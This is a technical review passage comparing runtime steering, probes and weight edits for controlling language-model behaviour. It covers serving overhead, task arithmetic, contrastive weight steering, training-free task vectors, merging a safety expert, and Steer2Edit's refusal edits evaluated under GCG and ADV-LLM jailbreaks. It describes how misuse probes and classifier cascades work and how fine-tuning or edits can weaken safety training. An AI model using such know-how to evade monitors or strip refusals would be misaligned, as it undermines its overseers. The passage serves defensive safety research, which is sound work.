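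Xu and colleagues' baseline also looks slow. An A6000 can read the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model in about 5 milliseconds, a third of the time they measured. If their baseline ran without CUDA graphs, their comparison leaves out the largest slowdown from steering, which comes from losing the graphs. This would explain why their figures are so much lower than Blum and colleagues' figures for EasySteer. Xu and colleagues found that steering reduced throughput by 4–12% when the server processed many requests together, depending on the number of layers and the length of the answers. Blum and colleagues ran four applications in EasySteer's eager mode and measured losses of 56–82% against a server that used CUDA graphs. The same four applications lost at most 6% on ORIGAMI.

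The extra 5 milliseconds in Belitsky and colleagues' test are harder to explain. Both runs used the same library, and a GPU adds one vector in a few microseconds. The Python package that applied the vector probably added the time, although they don't break the delay down. The gap between the runs grew when they raised the batch size to 16.

Steering overhead also varies with load within a single system. Xu and colleagues applied three vectors at every layer and lost 9% of throughput when generating long answers in batches, but 34% when generating short answers one request at a time. A user waiting for an answer would notice the larger loss, although they describe the overhead as modest in all configurations. Each pass has some fixed overhead, which a busy server spreads over many requests. A server with little traffic therefore loses proportionally more to steering, though it also has spare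 capacity.

Some runtime methods add enough computation to slow generation noticeably even with optimised software. Jin and colleagues replace the steering vector with a small network that takes a written description of the desired behaviour and runs three times for every token. The network has 97.6 million parameters for Gemma-2-2B, where generation took 1.52 times as long, and 255 million for Gemma-2-9B, where it took 1.39 times as long. They expect optimised code to reduce the overhead to 25–30% on the smaller model and 18–22% on the larger.

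Other methods do no steering work during generation. Belitsky and colleagues timed ordinary steering only as a comparison for their own method, cache steering. After the model processes the prompt, cache steering adds a vector to the keys and values stored for one token position at each layer. Every later token attends to the changed entries, so a single intervention affects the whole answer. The time per token stayed at about 10 milliseconds. A method like this can be switched on for one request and adds almost no time per token, which would leave a weight edit with almost no advantage in speed. But Belitsky and colleagues used it to make models reason step by step, and it remains to be seen how well it would control refusals. Cache steering can also make answers slower by making them longer. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lengthened the average answer from 156 to 297 tokens, so an answer took nearly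 twice as long although each token took the same time.

### Probes and classifiers

Steering vectors are one of several runtime safeguards that an edit might replace. Blum and colleagues mention that Google runs probes in Gemini to detect misuse, and that Anthropic has tested cascades of classifiers on real traffic. In a cascade, a probe that needs little compute checks every request and passes suspicious ones to more elaborate checks.

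A cascade's average overhead depends on the share of requests the first stage passes on. Suppose, for illustration, that the first-stage probe adds 0.5% to the work for every request, and the second stage adds 20% for the 2% of requests it receives. The average overhead is 0.5% + 0.02 × 20%, or 0.9%. Even a second stage that needs a lot of compute adds little on average if the first stage rarely passes requests on. If the first stage passed on 20% of requests instead, the overhead would be 4.5%.

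Probes add much more overhead when they rely on a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a far longer list of features, most of them zero. In Blum and colleagues' tests, a sparse autoencoder at one layer raised inter-token latency by 2.6–9.1%, depending on the model. Autoencoders at five layers raised it by 13.5–42.8% and cut throughput by as much as 29.9%. Part of the throughput loss comes from the memory they use. In a test with Llama-3.1-70B, five autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs, which left less room for the KV cache and therefore allowed fewer simultaneous requests. Disabling the autoencoders' kernels raised the rate of completed requests by 12%, and returning their memory to the cache raised it by another 20%.

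An edit slows inference less than any of these, but it doesn't give the operator a score. With a probe, the operator can log the score, use it to alert a human reviewer or use it to route a request to a stricter model. An edited model only produces text, so the operator has to read the answer to learn that it refused. Blum and colleagues also cite Google's experience that probes need to change as the kinds of input change. Updating a probe is easier than updating an edit, because replacing a small classifier doesn't change the main model's behaviour.

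A developer can use a weight edit together with a probe, but the edit changes the activations that the probe reads. The developer should therefore check the probe's accuracy again after the edit, and may have to retrain the probe.

### When an edit pays for itself

Suppose that making an edit takes 8 GPU-hours and that the edit replaces steering that reduces throughput by 1.84%. Each GPU-hour of steered serving wastes 0.0184 GPU-hours, so the edit has saved as much compute as it used after 8 / 0.0184, or about 435 GPU-hours of serving. A fleet of 100 busy GPUs reaches that point in about 4.3 hours and a single GPU in about 18 days. Kasliwal and colleagues make a similar break-even argument for C-ΔΘ.

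The result depends heavily on the overhead, so the table repeats the calculation for the 0.3% overhead Zhu and Khalili measured and for the largest losses Blum and colleagues found, both for the four steering applications on ORIGAMI and for EasySteer's split mode.

| Throughput lost to steering | GPU-hours to break even | On 100 GPUs | On one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2,667 | 27 hours | 111 days |
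| 1.84% | 435 | 4.3 hours | 18 days |
| 6% | 133 | 1.3 hours | 5.6 days |
| 39% | 21 | 12 minutes | 21 hours |

The calculation assumes that the GPUs are always busy. If they would otherwise be idle, a 1.84% saving in throughput has no benefit. The calculation also counts all the preparation against the edit, although steering needs preparation too. The WAQS rule uses the same probe whether a developer folds it into the weights or runs it during generation, so folding it requires almost no extra preparation.

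Testing can easily take more GPU time than the edit. The developer has to measure refusals, over-refusals and utility on the new checkpoint before releasing it. If that took 100 GPU-hours, the total would rise to 108 and the break-even point at 1.84% to about 5,900 GPU-hours, which would take 2.4 days to reach on 100 GPUs or eight months on one. Steering also changes the model's behaviour and needs much the same tests, so only the difference in testing should count against the edit. Unlike steering, an edit also requires the developer to distribute a new checkpoint and rebuild any quantised copies, which store the weights at lower precision.

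For a company with 10,000 busy GPUs, a 1.84% saving equals the work of 184 GPUs, and these costs are trivial by comparison. Someone who runs a model on one or two GPUs will hardly notice the saving unless the alternative is slow, like EasySteer's split mode.

### Speculative decoding

Many servers speed up generation with speculative decoding. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. It keeps the proposals up to the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own. If it accepts each proposal independently with probability a, and the draft model proposes four tokens at a time, an average pass yields

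1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴ tokens.

With an acceptance rate a of 80%, this comes to 3.36 tokens per pass. At 79%, it is 3.30, or 1.9% less. A one-percentage-point drop in the acceptance rate would therefore cancel the saving from removing a 1.84% overhead.

An edit could cause such a drop, because the draft model still predicts what the original model would have written. If the draft model proposes the opening of a helpful answer where the edited model would refuse, the edited model rejects it. The drop may be brief, since the draft model can continue a refusal once the first words are in the text. An edit that also changed the wording of ordinary answers would cause a larger drop, because those answers make up most of the traffic.

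Runtime steering causes the same mismatch, since it also changes the main model's predictions. If an edit reproduces a steering rule exactly, both have the same acceptance rate. An edited model can therefore be slower than the original under speculative decoding, but this doesn't weaken the case for replacing a steering rule with an equivalent edit. A developer can check for this slowdown by measuring the acceptance rate before and after the edit, separately on ordinary and harmful prompts, and can retrain the draft model if the rate falls.

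### Switching and removal

Steering adds overhead, but it lets the operator control individual requests. A service could refuse medical questions from the public but answer them for doctors, with both kinds of request in the same batch. Doing this with weight edits requires two checkpoints. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the second copy takes another 16 GB of GPU memory or a separate group of GPUs, whereas a steering vector takes 8 KB. Requests for different checkpoints also can't share a batch, so each fetch of the weights serves fewer users.

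A developer can avoid the second copy by storing a low-rank edit as an adapter. For a rank-one update, the server keeps the original matrix and the vectors u and k, and adds λu(kᵀh) to the output for selected requests. Blum and colleagues point to Punica and S-LoRA, which already apply different adapters to different requests from one base model. But with an adapter, the server computes the edit for each token, which makes it another runtime method.

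With ORIGAMI's switch, steering is also quicker to remove than a weight edit. Without the switch, turning an application off while keeping CUDA graphs means restarting the server, which took 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds for Qwen3-32B. About 70% of that time went into recording the graphs. The server can't answer requests while it restarts, and requests in progress lose their KV caches. Replacing an edited checkpoint with the original normally requires a similar restart. An operator with many servers can restart them one after another, so users may not notice an interruption, but the faulty behaviour continues until the last server has restarted.

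Per-request control has drawbacks that don't appear in the throughput figures. Servers often keep the KV cache for a common opening, such as a system prompt, and reuse it for many requests. Steering that acts on the prompt changes the keys and values in later layers, so steered and unsteered requests can't safely share those cached entries. ORIGAMI doesn't yet support different applications for requests that share a cached opening. It also leaves some fused kernels split when an application is inactive, so Blum and colleagues' finding that inactive applications add no overhead may not hold for all of them.

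Ostermann and colleagues recommend changing the weights when the new behaviour should be global and lasting, and steering when it should be temporary or depend on the context. By that standard, a refusal that applies to every user belongs in the weights, even if the time saved is small. They also warn that steering makes it harder to establish who or what is responsible for a deployed system's behaviour, because it can change while the system is running. An edited checkpoint is a record of the change, but someone investigating a steered system would also need to know which vectors were active for the request. A mistake in the server's configuration could also switch off a steered safeguard without altering the model.

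## Adding and subtracting weight differences: task vectors with and without fine-tuning

WAQS starts from a steering rule and calculates the weights that reproduce it. Another family of edits starts from the weights. A developer trains a copy of the model to show some behaviour, subtracts the original weights from the copy's, and uses the difference as a direction in which to move the model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called this difference a task vector. If θ stands for all the weights, then

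τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

θ(new) = θ + λτ

Setting λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. A negative λ moves the weights the other way, which should weaken the behaviour. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues first fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting vector from the original model cut the share to 0.8%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did slightly worse on both measures (1.8% and 17.2). Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the toxic comments less likely, eliminated toxic outputs but pushed perplexity above ten billion.

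Subtraction was less reliable on chat models that already refuse some requests. In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral on harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtracted the resulting weight difference. This made harmful answers more common in nine of ten tests, but subtracting only the largest entries of the difference made them less common in all ten. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, Llama 2 gave unsafe answers 19.8% of the time before the edit, 21.7% after subtracting the full difference and 12.9% after subtracting only its largest entries. Llama 2's largest improvement, from 31.6% to 9.6%, is weaker evidence because it came on the same questions used to compute the weight difference.

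### Contrasting two fine-tuned copies

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including the topics and style of the training answers. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, use a second fine-tuning run to cancel some of this. Their method, contrastive weight steering, has four steps:

1. Ask the model simple questions under a system prompt that demands a trait, such as sycophancy, and again under one that demands the opposite.
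2. Fine-tune one copy on the first set of answers and another on the second. Leave out the system prompts, so that each copy learns to behave that way unprompted.
3. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's.
4. Multiply the difference by a factor k and add it to the model, or subtract it to suppress the trait.

The subtraction in the third step largely cancels whatever both runs teach. Kasliwal and colleagues use contrastive weight steering as a baseline for refusal. Their own method, C-ΔΘ, applies a similar subtraction to a small part of the network.

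Fierro and Roger mainly wanted to know how far the effect of weight steering carries beyond the training questions. They compared it with activation steering using persona vectors, which are difference-in-means vectors for character traits. On sycophancy questions unlike those in the training data, activation steering was surprisingly weak, and weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. When they steered towards "evil", activation steering again carried over less well, this time to multiple-choice questions about ethical choices. When the model reasoned before answering, its final choice also contradicted its reasoning more often under activation steering than under weight steering.

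The comparison relies heavily on one form of activation steering, although an appendix adds a version that steers every layer. In an informal replication posted under the announcement, a reader called wassname tried to lower a model's deference to authority without changing its other moral attitudes. Weight steering beat a carefully written prompt but scored below eight methods that act on activations. The reader describes this evidence as anecdotal, but it is a reason not to assume that weight steering's advantage over activation steering is general.

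### Correcting drift after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model for one job can weaken its safety behaviour, and adding a weight vector may restore some of it. Fierro and Roger trained a model never to refuse school mathematics problems, then tested it on harmful questions phrased as such problems. They built a refusal vector using only blatantly harmful questions. Adding it to the weights worked, but activation steering based on the same data did not. Mixing refusal examples into the fine-tuning data also generalised surprisingly far, so the edit is more useful when someone else has already done the training, and a developer who still controls the fine-tuning may not need it.

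In another test, users suggested answers to greatest-common-divisor problems. Their suggestions were always right in training, so the model learned to defer to them. This led it to wrong answers in the evaluation, where the suggestions were always wrong. Weight steering again corrected this better than activation steering.

*LSSF* (2026) creates a safety vector by fine-tuning a safe model on harmful answers and reversing the sign of the weight difference, because breaking a model's safeguards takes far less data than building them. It then extracts the low-rank part of that vector and adds it to the model that needs repair. Blending an adapted model's weights with those of the original can also help. *BYOL* (2026) reports that versions of Google's Gemma 3 adapted to Chichewa and Māori did worst on tests of bias and toxicity, while blends of the adapted and original weights closely matched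 the original.

### Training-free task vectors

In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) construct a similar direction without fine-tuning. They apply a rank-one update to the attention block's output projection in several layers, so they need an output direction and an input direction for each layer.

The output direction is a steering vector, s. The model answers 20 questions ten times under each of ten prompts, five that induce the trait and five that suppress it, which gives up to 1,000 answers per side. A language model judge removes answers that are incoherent or don't fit the intended behaviour. Perin and colleagues then take the difference between the projection's mean outputs for the two sets of answers and scale it to length 1 to get s.

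For the input direction, they average the vectors that enter the projection on the same data. Call this average μ. They then apply a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits the matrix W into separate channels. Channel i detects an input direction vᵢ, multiplies its strength by a number σᵢ, and writes the result along an output direction. The input direction of the edit is a weighted sum over all the channels:

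q = Σ sign(μᵀvᵢ) σᵢ vᵢ

W′ = W + α s qᵀ

The strength α lies between 0.01 and 0.05. The sign is +1 if the average input points along vᵢ and −1 if it points the other way, so every channel pushes in the same direction for the average input.

Suppose W has two channels, with v₁ = (1, 0), σ₁ = 3, v₂ = (0, 1) and σ₂ = 1, and the average input is (−2, 1). Without the sign rule, q would be (3, 1) and qᵀμ would be −5, so an edit meant to add the trait would remove it. With the rule, q is (−3, 1) and qᵀμ is 7. At α = 0.05, the edit adds 0.35 times s to the output for the average input.

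Perin and colleagues prove three properties, the first of which is norm matching. The update s qᵀ has the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) as W, so α = 0.04 means an edit 4% as large as the matrix. This makes strengths comparable across layers, but it can make an edit sound gentler than it is, because W spreads its norm over thousands of channels while the edit puts all of its own into one. If W had 4,096 equally strong channels, its norm would be 64 times the strength of each, and a 4% edit would be about 2.6 times as strong as any single channel. Real matrices have a few dominant channels, so the ratio is smaller, but the edit is still concentrated in one channel.

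The update pushes the output for the average input μ along s, never against it, because qᵀμ equals Σ σᵢ|μᵀvᵢ|, which can't be negative. This steering property is guaranteed only for the average input. In the example, an input of (2, −1) would receive a push of −0.35, away from the trait.

The third property, linearity, is what allows developers to add and subtract these edits. For a given matrix and a given μ, q doesn't depend on the steering vector. Adding the edits for two traits therefore gives

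α s₁qᵀ + α s₂qᵀ = α(s₁ + s₂)qᵀ

which is the edit for the combined steering vector. In practice, each trait has its own set of answers and so its own μ. Where the two averages fall on opposite sides of some vᵢ, the signs differ, q₁ is not equal to q₂, and the sum no longer reduces to one edit for the combined vector. Perin and colleagues acknowledge that linearity is then only approximate. Even exact linearity would apply to the weights and not to behaviour, since later layers respond non-linearly to what the edited ones write.

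The method saves less work than its name suggests, because it still requires answers, judging and a search for good settings. Contrastive weight steering uses the same kind of answers and, in Perin and colleagues' version, adds only two LoRA runs of at most 100 steps each.

### Amplifying and suppressing traits

Perin and colleagues tested three traits on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A language model rated answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. For each method, they chose the settings that amplified the trait most while keeping coherence at 70 or above. The table gives trait scores after amplification. "Steering" means adding a persona vector at one layer during generation. Steer2Edit, by Sun and colleagues, turns a steering vector into many small rank-one edits.

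| Model and trait | Unedited | Steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free | Task vector | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0.0 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 95.6 | 90.7 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17.0 | 61.5 | 89.3 | 98.6 | 94.5 | 99.1 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 3.6 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 94.6 | 89.6 | 87.1 |
| Qwen, evil | 0.0 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11.5 | 89.0 | 94.2 | 99.8 | 74.0 | 100.0 |
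| Qwen, sycophancy | 4.4 | 90.5 | 50.4 | 89.8 | 60.1 | 91.0 |

Safety work usually needs to suppress a trait. To test this, Perin and colleagues kept the same settings and reversed the sign. The next table gives the trait score, MMLU score and GSM8K score, in that order.

| Model and trait | Unedited | Steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free | Task vector | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
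| Llama, evil | 95.4 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 58.7 / 68.7 / 74.9 | 0.1 / 63.6 / 77.1 | 0.5 / 68.3 / 76.7 | 8.6 / 67.6 / 75.9 | 1.6 / 68.4 / 77.2 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 79.1 / 67.2 / 77.3 | 5.3 / 64.4 / 75.4 | 1.9 / 68.5 / 78.5 | 26.0 / 67.4 / 75.6 | 3.3 / 64.2 / 0.3 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 53.7 / 68.1 / 76.3 | 5.3 / 62.2 / 72.8 | 14.6 / 68.4 / 77.0 | 32.3 / 67.0 / 76.7 | 24.9 / 68.0 / 77.6 |
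| Qwen, evil | 69.9 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 12.8 / 71.6 / 78.3 | 0.0 / 69.9 / 75.7 | 0.2 / 71.5 / 77.6 | 24.5 / 71.7 / 79.7 | 0.0 / 70.9 / 15.7 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 38.6 / 71.0 / 74.3 | 34.3 / 24.1 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 69.7 / 72.6 | 33.7 / 71.9 / 76.7 | 0.0 / 71.4 / 74.6 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 10.9 / 71.5 / 75.6 | 3.7 / 69.4 / 72.7 | 3.1 / 71.7 / 78.7 | 10.5 / 71.7 / 79.8 | 5.8 / 71.4 / 80.4 |

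The unedited Llama model scored 95.4% for evil in the suppression test because system prompts told it to display the trait. Without such a prompt, it scored zero. The test therefore measures how well an edit holds up against an instruction to misbehave, rather than how well it removes a fault the model has by default.

Training-free vectors had the best overall balance of suppression and utility. They suppressed all six traits strongly, and the largest loss on either utility test was 5.9 points. Steer2Edit suppressed three of the six more strongly, but it lowered Llama's MMLU score by four to six points and, in the hallucination test, reduced Qwen's to the level of guessing. Since nobody tuned any method for suppression, some of these failures may come from edits that were too strong.

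Subtracting the sycophancy vector cut Llama's score under sycophantic prompts from 92.1 to 14.6, but it had a much smaller effect on tests of the model's default behaviour. In those tests, sycophancy scores fell from 95.3 to 92.1 on research, from 91.2 to 88.2 on philosophy and from 83.5 to 75.3 on politics. These experiments don't measure refusals of harmful requests, and Perin and colleagues warn that even benign edits may weaken a model's safety training.

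They also compared their edit with steering at the same layer, over a range of strengths, and the edit still gave the better trade-off. They attribute this to encoding the intervention in the weights, but that can't be the whole explanation, because applying the same rank-one update at runtime would produce the same outputs. A likelier reason is that the edit's effect on the activations varies with the input, as it does in WAQS.

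### The GSM8K collapse

Subtracting the hallucination direction by contrastive weight steering lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.3% to 64.2% and its GSM8K score from 77.1% to 0.3%. Steer2Edit's hallucination edit left Llama with nearly the same MMLU score, 64.4%, but a GSM8K score of 75.4%, so testing only on MMLU would not have revealed how much more damage contrastive weight steering did.

An MMLU answer is a single letter, whereas a GSM8K solution runs to many tokens, over which small faults can accumulate. Suppose the edit gave each token a 6% chance of an error that makes the final answer wrong. MMLU accuracy would drop from 68.3% to about 64.2%. A 90-token GSM8K solution would have about a 0.4% chance of containing no such error, so GSM8K accuracy would drop from 77.1% to about 0.3%. Real errors are not independent and don't always make the answer wrong, but the calculation shows that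 the same damage could produce both scores.

The scores don't show what the model wrote in place of solutions. It may have lost track of its reasoning, declined to commit to an answer because the edit pushes it away from making things up, or answered in a form that the scoring software couldn't read. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it also hurt performance, with MMLU at 63.3% and GSM8K at 36.1%, which is some evidence that the edit was too large. A smaller k might have avoided the collapse. The judge's coherence rating gave some warning, falling from 91 to 65.

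In another case, contrastive weight steering against evil lowered Qwen's MMLU score by less than one point but reduced its GSM8K score from 78.5% to 15.7%. Fierro and Roger had acknowledged that they checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests and that the method needed broader ones.

GSM8K can also fail to detect damage. When Perin and colleagues added together the training-free edits against hallucination and sycophancy, Llama's mathematics score rose to 80.4%. But its coherence on the sycophancy questions was only 62, compared with 90 for the sycophancy edit alone.

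### Combining several edits

Combining edits worsens the side effects of most methods. With all three traits suppressed in Llama, the GSM8K score fell to 55.0% under runtime steering, 32.9% with task vectors, 32.3% with Steer2Edit and 1.5% with contrastive weight steering. The training-free combination scored 79.2%, and all three trait scores were below 2. It did less well on Qwen, where the GSM8K score fell by 9 points to 69.6%.

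Part of this success comes from overlap between the traits. The hallucination edit alone cut Llama's evil score from 95.4 to 26.2 and its sycophancy score from 92.1 to 50.6. On Qwen it nearly eliminated evil and left sycophancy at 6.6. The other edits therefore had less to remove, and combining edits for unrelated behaviours might not work as well.

### Merging a safety expert into a production model

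Commercial developers also combine weight differences, on a much larger scale. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere built a 111-billion-parameter model for businesses by training six experts and merging them. One expert specialised in safety, and the others covered code, mathematics, multilingual use, long documents and retrieval (answering from supplied sources). Cohere merged the six after supervised fine-tuning, trained six new experts from the merged model with preference data and reinforcement learning, and then merged those too.

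The merge was a weighted average of the experts' weights, with proportions that sum to 1. Since all six experts started from the same model θ₀, this is task arithmetic in another form:

Σ wᵢθᵢ = θ₀ + Σ wᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

The merge adds the experts' task vectors, each multiplied by that expert's proportion wᵢ. Cohere also tried task vectors with free coefficients and found no significant improvement. The merged model needs no more computation per token than a single expert, whereas running several experts together or routing requests between them would take more computation or memory.

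On average, the merged model scored 1.8% below the relevant expert. The final model's safety results were good for their time. It gave safe answers to 70.4% of prompts meant to elicit harmful content, compared with 30.2% for Cohere's previous large model, and refused 1.1% of the safe prompts in XSTest. But these figures describe the whole pipeline, including a further round of training after the second merge. Cohere calls this step polishing and credits it with the biggest effect on the model's ability to respond safely and helpfully. Command A therefore shows that safety-tuned weights can be merged into a commercial model, but not that merging alone made the model safe.

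Averaging six experts equally keeps only a sixth of each expert's weight change, which can badly weaken a safety expert. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports merges of small Qwen3.5 models that included a safety expert. At 4 billion parameters, the averaged model refused at most 25% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Task arithmetic reached 50%, and TIES, which keeps only the largest changes and resolves sign conflicts between experts, reached 68.5%. The paper's explanation is that refusal training changes a small part of the network, so pruning removes noise from the other experts and leaves the refusal signal intact. This fits Hazra and colleagues' finding that a harm vector worked only after pruning. Cohere may have avoided the problem because it searched for good proportions by hand, included some data from other domains in each expert's training, and polished the merged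 model.

Cohere found that evaluating each candidate merge was the bottleneck in its search, a problem that also applies to small edits. A merge takes little computation, but Cohere tracked about 500 metrics to choose its final model.

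## Turning a steering vector into many small edits: Steer2Edit

Perin and colleagues' training-free edit treats the attention block's output projection as one matrix and applies a single edit to it. Steer2Edit, by Sun and colleagues, divides the matrices that write to the residual stream into components, each an attention head or an MLP neuron, and edits each one separately. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads and about 352,000 neurons. A formula sets the edit strength for each of them, and for safety edits that strength is usually zero.

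Each component has its own small matrix W. For a head in Llama-2-7B, W is a 4,096 × 128 slice of the output projection. For a neuron, it is one column of the down-projection. Steer2Edit edits W with a rank-one update, λukᵀ, where u and k are unit vectors. It starts from a steering vector v for each layer's attention block and another for its MLP block.

For safety, v is the average activation over refusals of harmful requests minus the average over helpful answers to ordinary questions. The two sets differ in topic as well as in whether the model refused, so v probably captures harmful topics along with refusal.

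### Deriving the three parts of the edit

**The output direction u.** Sun and colleagues require the edit to change a component's output only along v. For an input h, the edit changes the output by λu(kᵀh). The change along any direction z at right angles to v is λ(zᵀu)(kᵀh), which must be zero for every input. Since kᵀh is non-zero for some inputs, zᵀu must be zero. This holds for every z at right angles to v, so u must lie along v. The method therefore uses v̂, which is v scaled to length 1.

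**The input direction k.** A component already writes more along v for some inputs than for others, and the score s(h) = vᵀWh measures how much. Sun and colleagues want the edit to act most on the inputs where this score is large, so they look for the k that gives the strongest correlation, positive or negative, between s(h) and the edit's push, which is proportional to kᵀh. Setting k to Wᵀv makes kᵀh equal to s(h), so the correlation is perfect. Scaling k to length 1 doesn't change the correlation.

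Putting u and k together gives

W′ = W + (λ / ‖Wᵀv̂‖) v̂v̂ᵀW

The edit multiplies the part of the component's output along v by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖ and leaves the rest unchanged. In WAQS terms, this is a quadratic steering rule with no constant, folded into the weights of one head or neuron.

**The strength λ.** Let μ be a component's average input. The importance score g is the cosine of the angle between v and the average output Wμ. It is positive if the component tends to write towards v and negative if it tends to write against it. Sun and colleagues choose the strengths that maximise

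Σ gᵢλᵢ − ρ Σ (α|λᵢ| + ½(1 − α)λᵢ²)

The first sum rewards edits that agree with the scores, and the second penalises large edits. ρ sets the weight of the penalty, with separate values for heads and neurons. α divides the penalty between its two terms and is not a steering strength here.

Each λ appears only in its own terms, so one component can be solved at a time. For a positive g and a positive λ, the slope of the expression is g − ρα − ρ(1 − α)λ. It reaches zero at λ = (g − ρα) / (ρ(1 − α)). If g is below ρα, the slope is negative from the start and the best λ is zero. Negative scores work the same way with the signs reversed, so the full rule is

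λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, which are within the range Sun and colleagues searched for Llama-2's attention heads, the threshold ρα is 0.16 and the divisor is 0.04. A head with g = 0.20 exceeds the threshold by 0.04, so its λ is 1. The last column of the table shows the results without a threshold, with α set to zero and ρ unchanged.

| Score g | λ with α = 0.8 | λ with α = 0 |
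|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −0.30 | −3.5 | −1.5 |

A negative λ can reverse a component's effect, although Sun and colleagues describe it as suppressing the component. Suppose ‖Wᵀv̂‖ is 0.5 for both the first head and the last. The edit then multiplies the first head's output along v by 3 and the last head's by −6, so the last head, which pushed against refusal before the edit, now pushes towards it six times as hard. For the average input, every edit adds a push towards v, because λ always has the same sign as the component's average score.

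### Safety gains and their cost

Sun and colleagues disguised harmful requests with two jailbreaks, GCG and ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM is the stronger attack, and uses a trained language model to write the text added after the request. The table shows the refusal rate, averaged over both attacks, and the GSM8K score, both in per cent, before and after the edit. DREAM-7B is a diffusion model, which starts from a blank answer and fills in its tokens over several passes.

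| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 49.9 | 88.2 | 24.1 | 18.9 |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 66.6 | 97.0 | 48.3 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9 | 98.2 | 86.1 | 85.0 |
| DREAM-7B | 51.5 | 88.0 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

The utility score is the average of GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CodeMMLU (multiple-choice programming questions). It fell from 35.5% to 28.0% on Llama-2-7B and from 33.8% to 18.8% on DREAM. On Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also accepts images, it barely changed, from 76.6% to 76.0%. A 3.2-point rise on CodeMMLU offset most of a 4.1-point fall on CommonsenseQA.

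Qwen's small performance loss is encouraging, but it can't be explained from one model alone. Size alone doesn't protect a model, since the 70-billion-parameter model lost 44% of its GSM8K score, twice the proportion that Llama-2-7B lost. Lower scores could also mean that the edited models refuse some ordinary questions, because accuracy alone doesn't separate refusals from worse reasoning.

The way Sun and colleagues chose their settings may have increased the loss of utility. They discarded candidates that produced gibberish on 20 simple prompts, then ranked the rest by the behaviour they wanted, here refusal. A developer who ranked candidates by both refusal and utility might pick a gentler edit. The search is easy to repeat because each candidate needs only the formula and a small validation test, and it took minutes per model.

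Steer2Edit measures over-refusal with about 1,000 harmless prompts that safety-tuned models often refuse. Llama-2-7B refused 60.1% of them before the edit and 66.4% after, so the share it answered fell by about a sixth, from 39.9% to 33.6%. Runtime steering did worse than the edit, with a refusal rate under attack 28 percentage points lower at roughly the same over-refusal rate.

### What a better trade-off establishes

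Sun and colleagues' main claim is that, at matched utility, Steer2Edit beats the strongest steering baseline by 17.2% on safety. On Qwen, for example, one steering strength and one edit both left utility at 76.0%, but the steered model refused 85.4% of attacks and the edited model refused 98.2%.

On the 70-billion-parameter model, the edit gave 97.0% refusals with 35.7% utility. Steering strong enough to bring utility down to 37.9% gave only 79.4% refusals, so the edit is clearly better at similar utility. But this comparison doesn't show whether the loss of utility is worth accepting. Moderate steering gave 78.9% refusals with 48.1% utility, and a service that mostly answers ordinary questions might prefer that.

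Steer2Edit also has an advantage in tuning. Sun and colleagues' main steering baseline has one setting, its strength, while Steer2Edit has three, and the final search for Llama-2-7B covered 125 combinations of them. More combinations give a method more chances to find a good one. Sun and colleagues chose the settings on held-out data, which guards against results that are pure luck but doesn't remove this advantage.

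The comparison also does not separate the effects of two differences between the methods. Steer2Edit selects relevant components and pushes each by an amount that depends on the input, while ordinary steering does neither. Sun and colleagues' newest comparison therefore adds two runtime methods that select small parts of the model: Li and colleagues' Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) and Feng and colleagues' AUSteer, which rescales selected activations. All results are for Llama-2-7B, in per cent.

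| Method | Refusals under attack | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| ITI, balanced setting | 70.5 | 27.2 |
| ITI, safest setting | 81.8 | 9.0 |
| AUSteer, balanced setting | 77.2 | 30.2 |
| AUSteer, safest setting | 87.5 | 16.0 |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2 | 28.0 |

Steer2Edit still has the best combination of a high refusal rate and moderate utility loss, although AUSteer's balanced setting keeps more utility. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that each method chose its own components, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the intervention's form. It also doesn't test weight edits against runtime interventions, because AUSteer's fixed multipliers can be folded into the weights too.

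Much of the gain could come from the choice of components. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* reports that, for refusal steering in four open models, steering only 28–48% of the components kept 88–101% of the full effect, while steering only the others mostly failed. A better test of Steer2Edit would apply a constant push and an input-dependent push to the same heads, at the same average strength.

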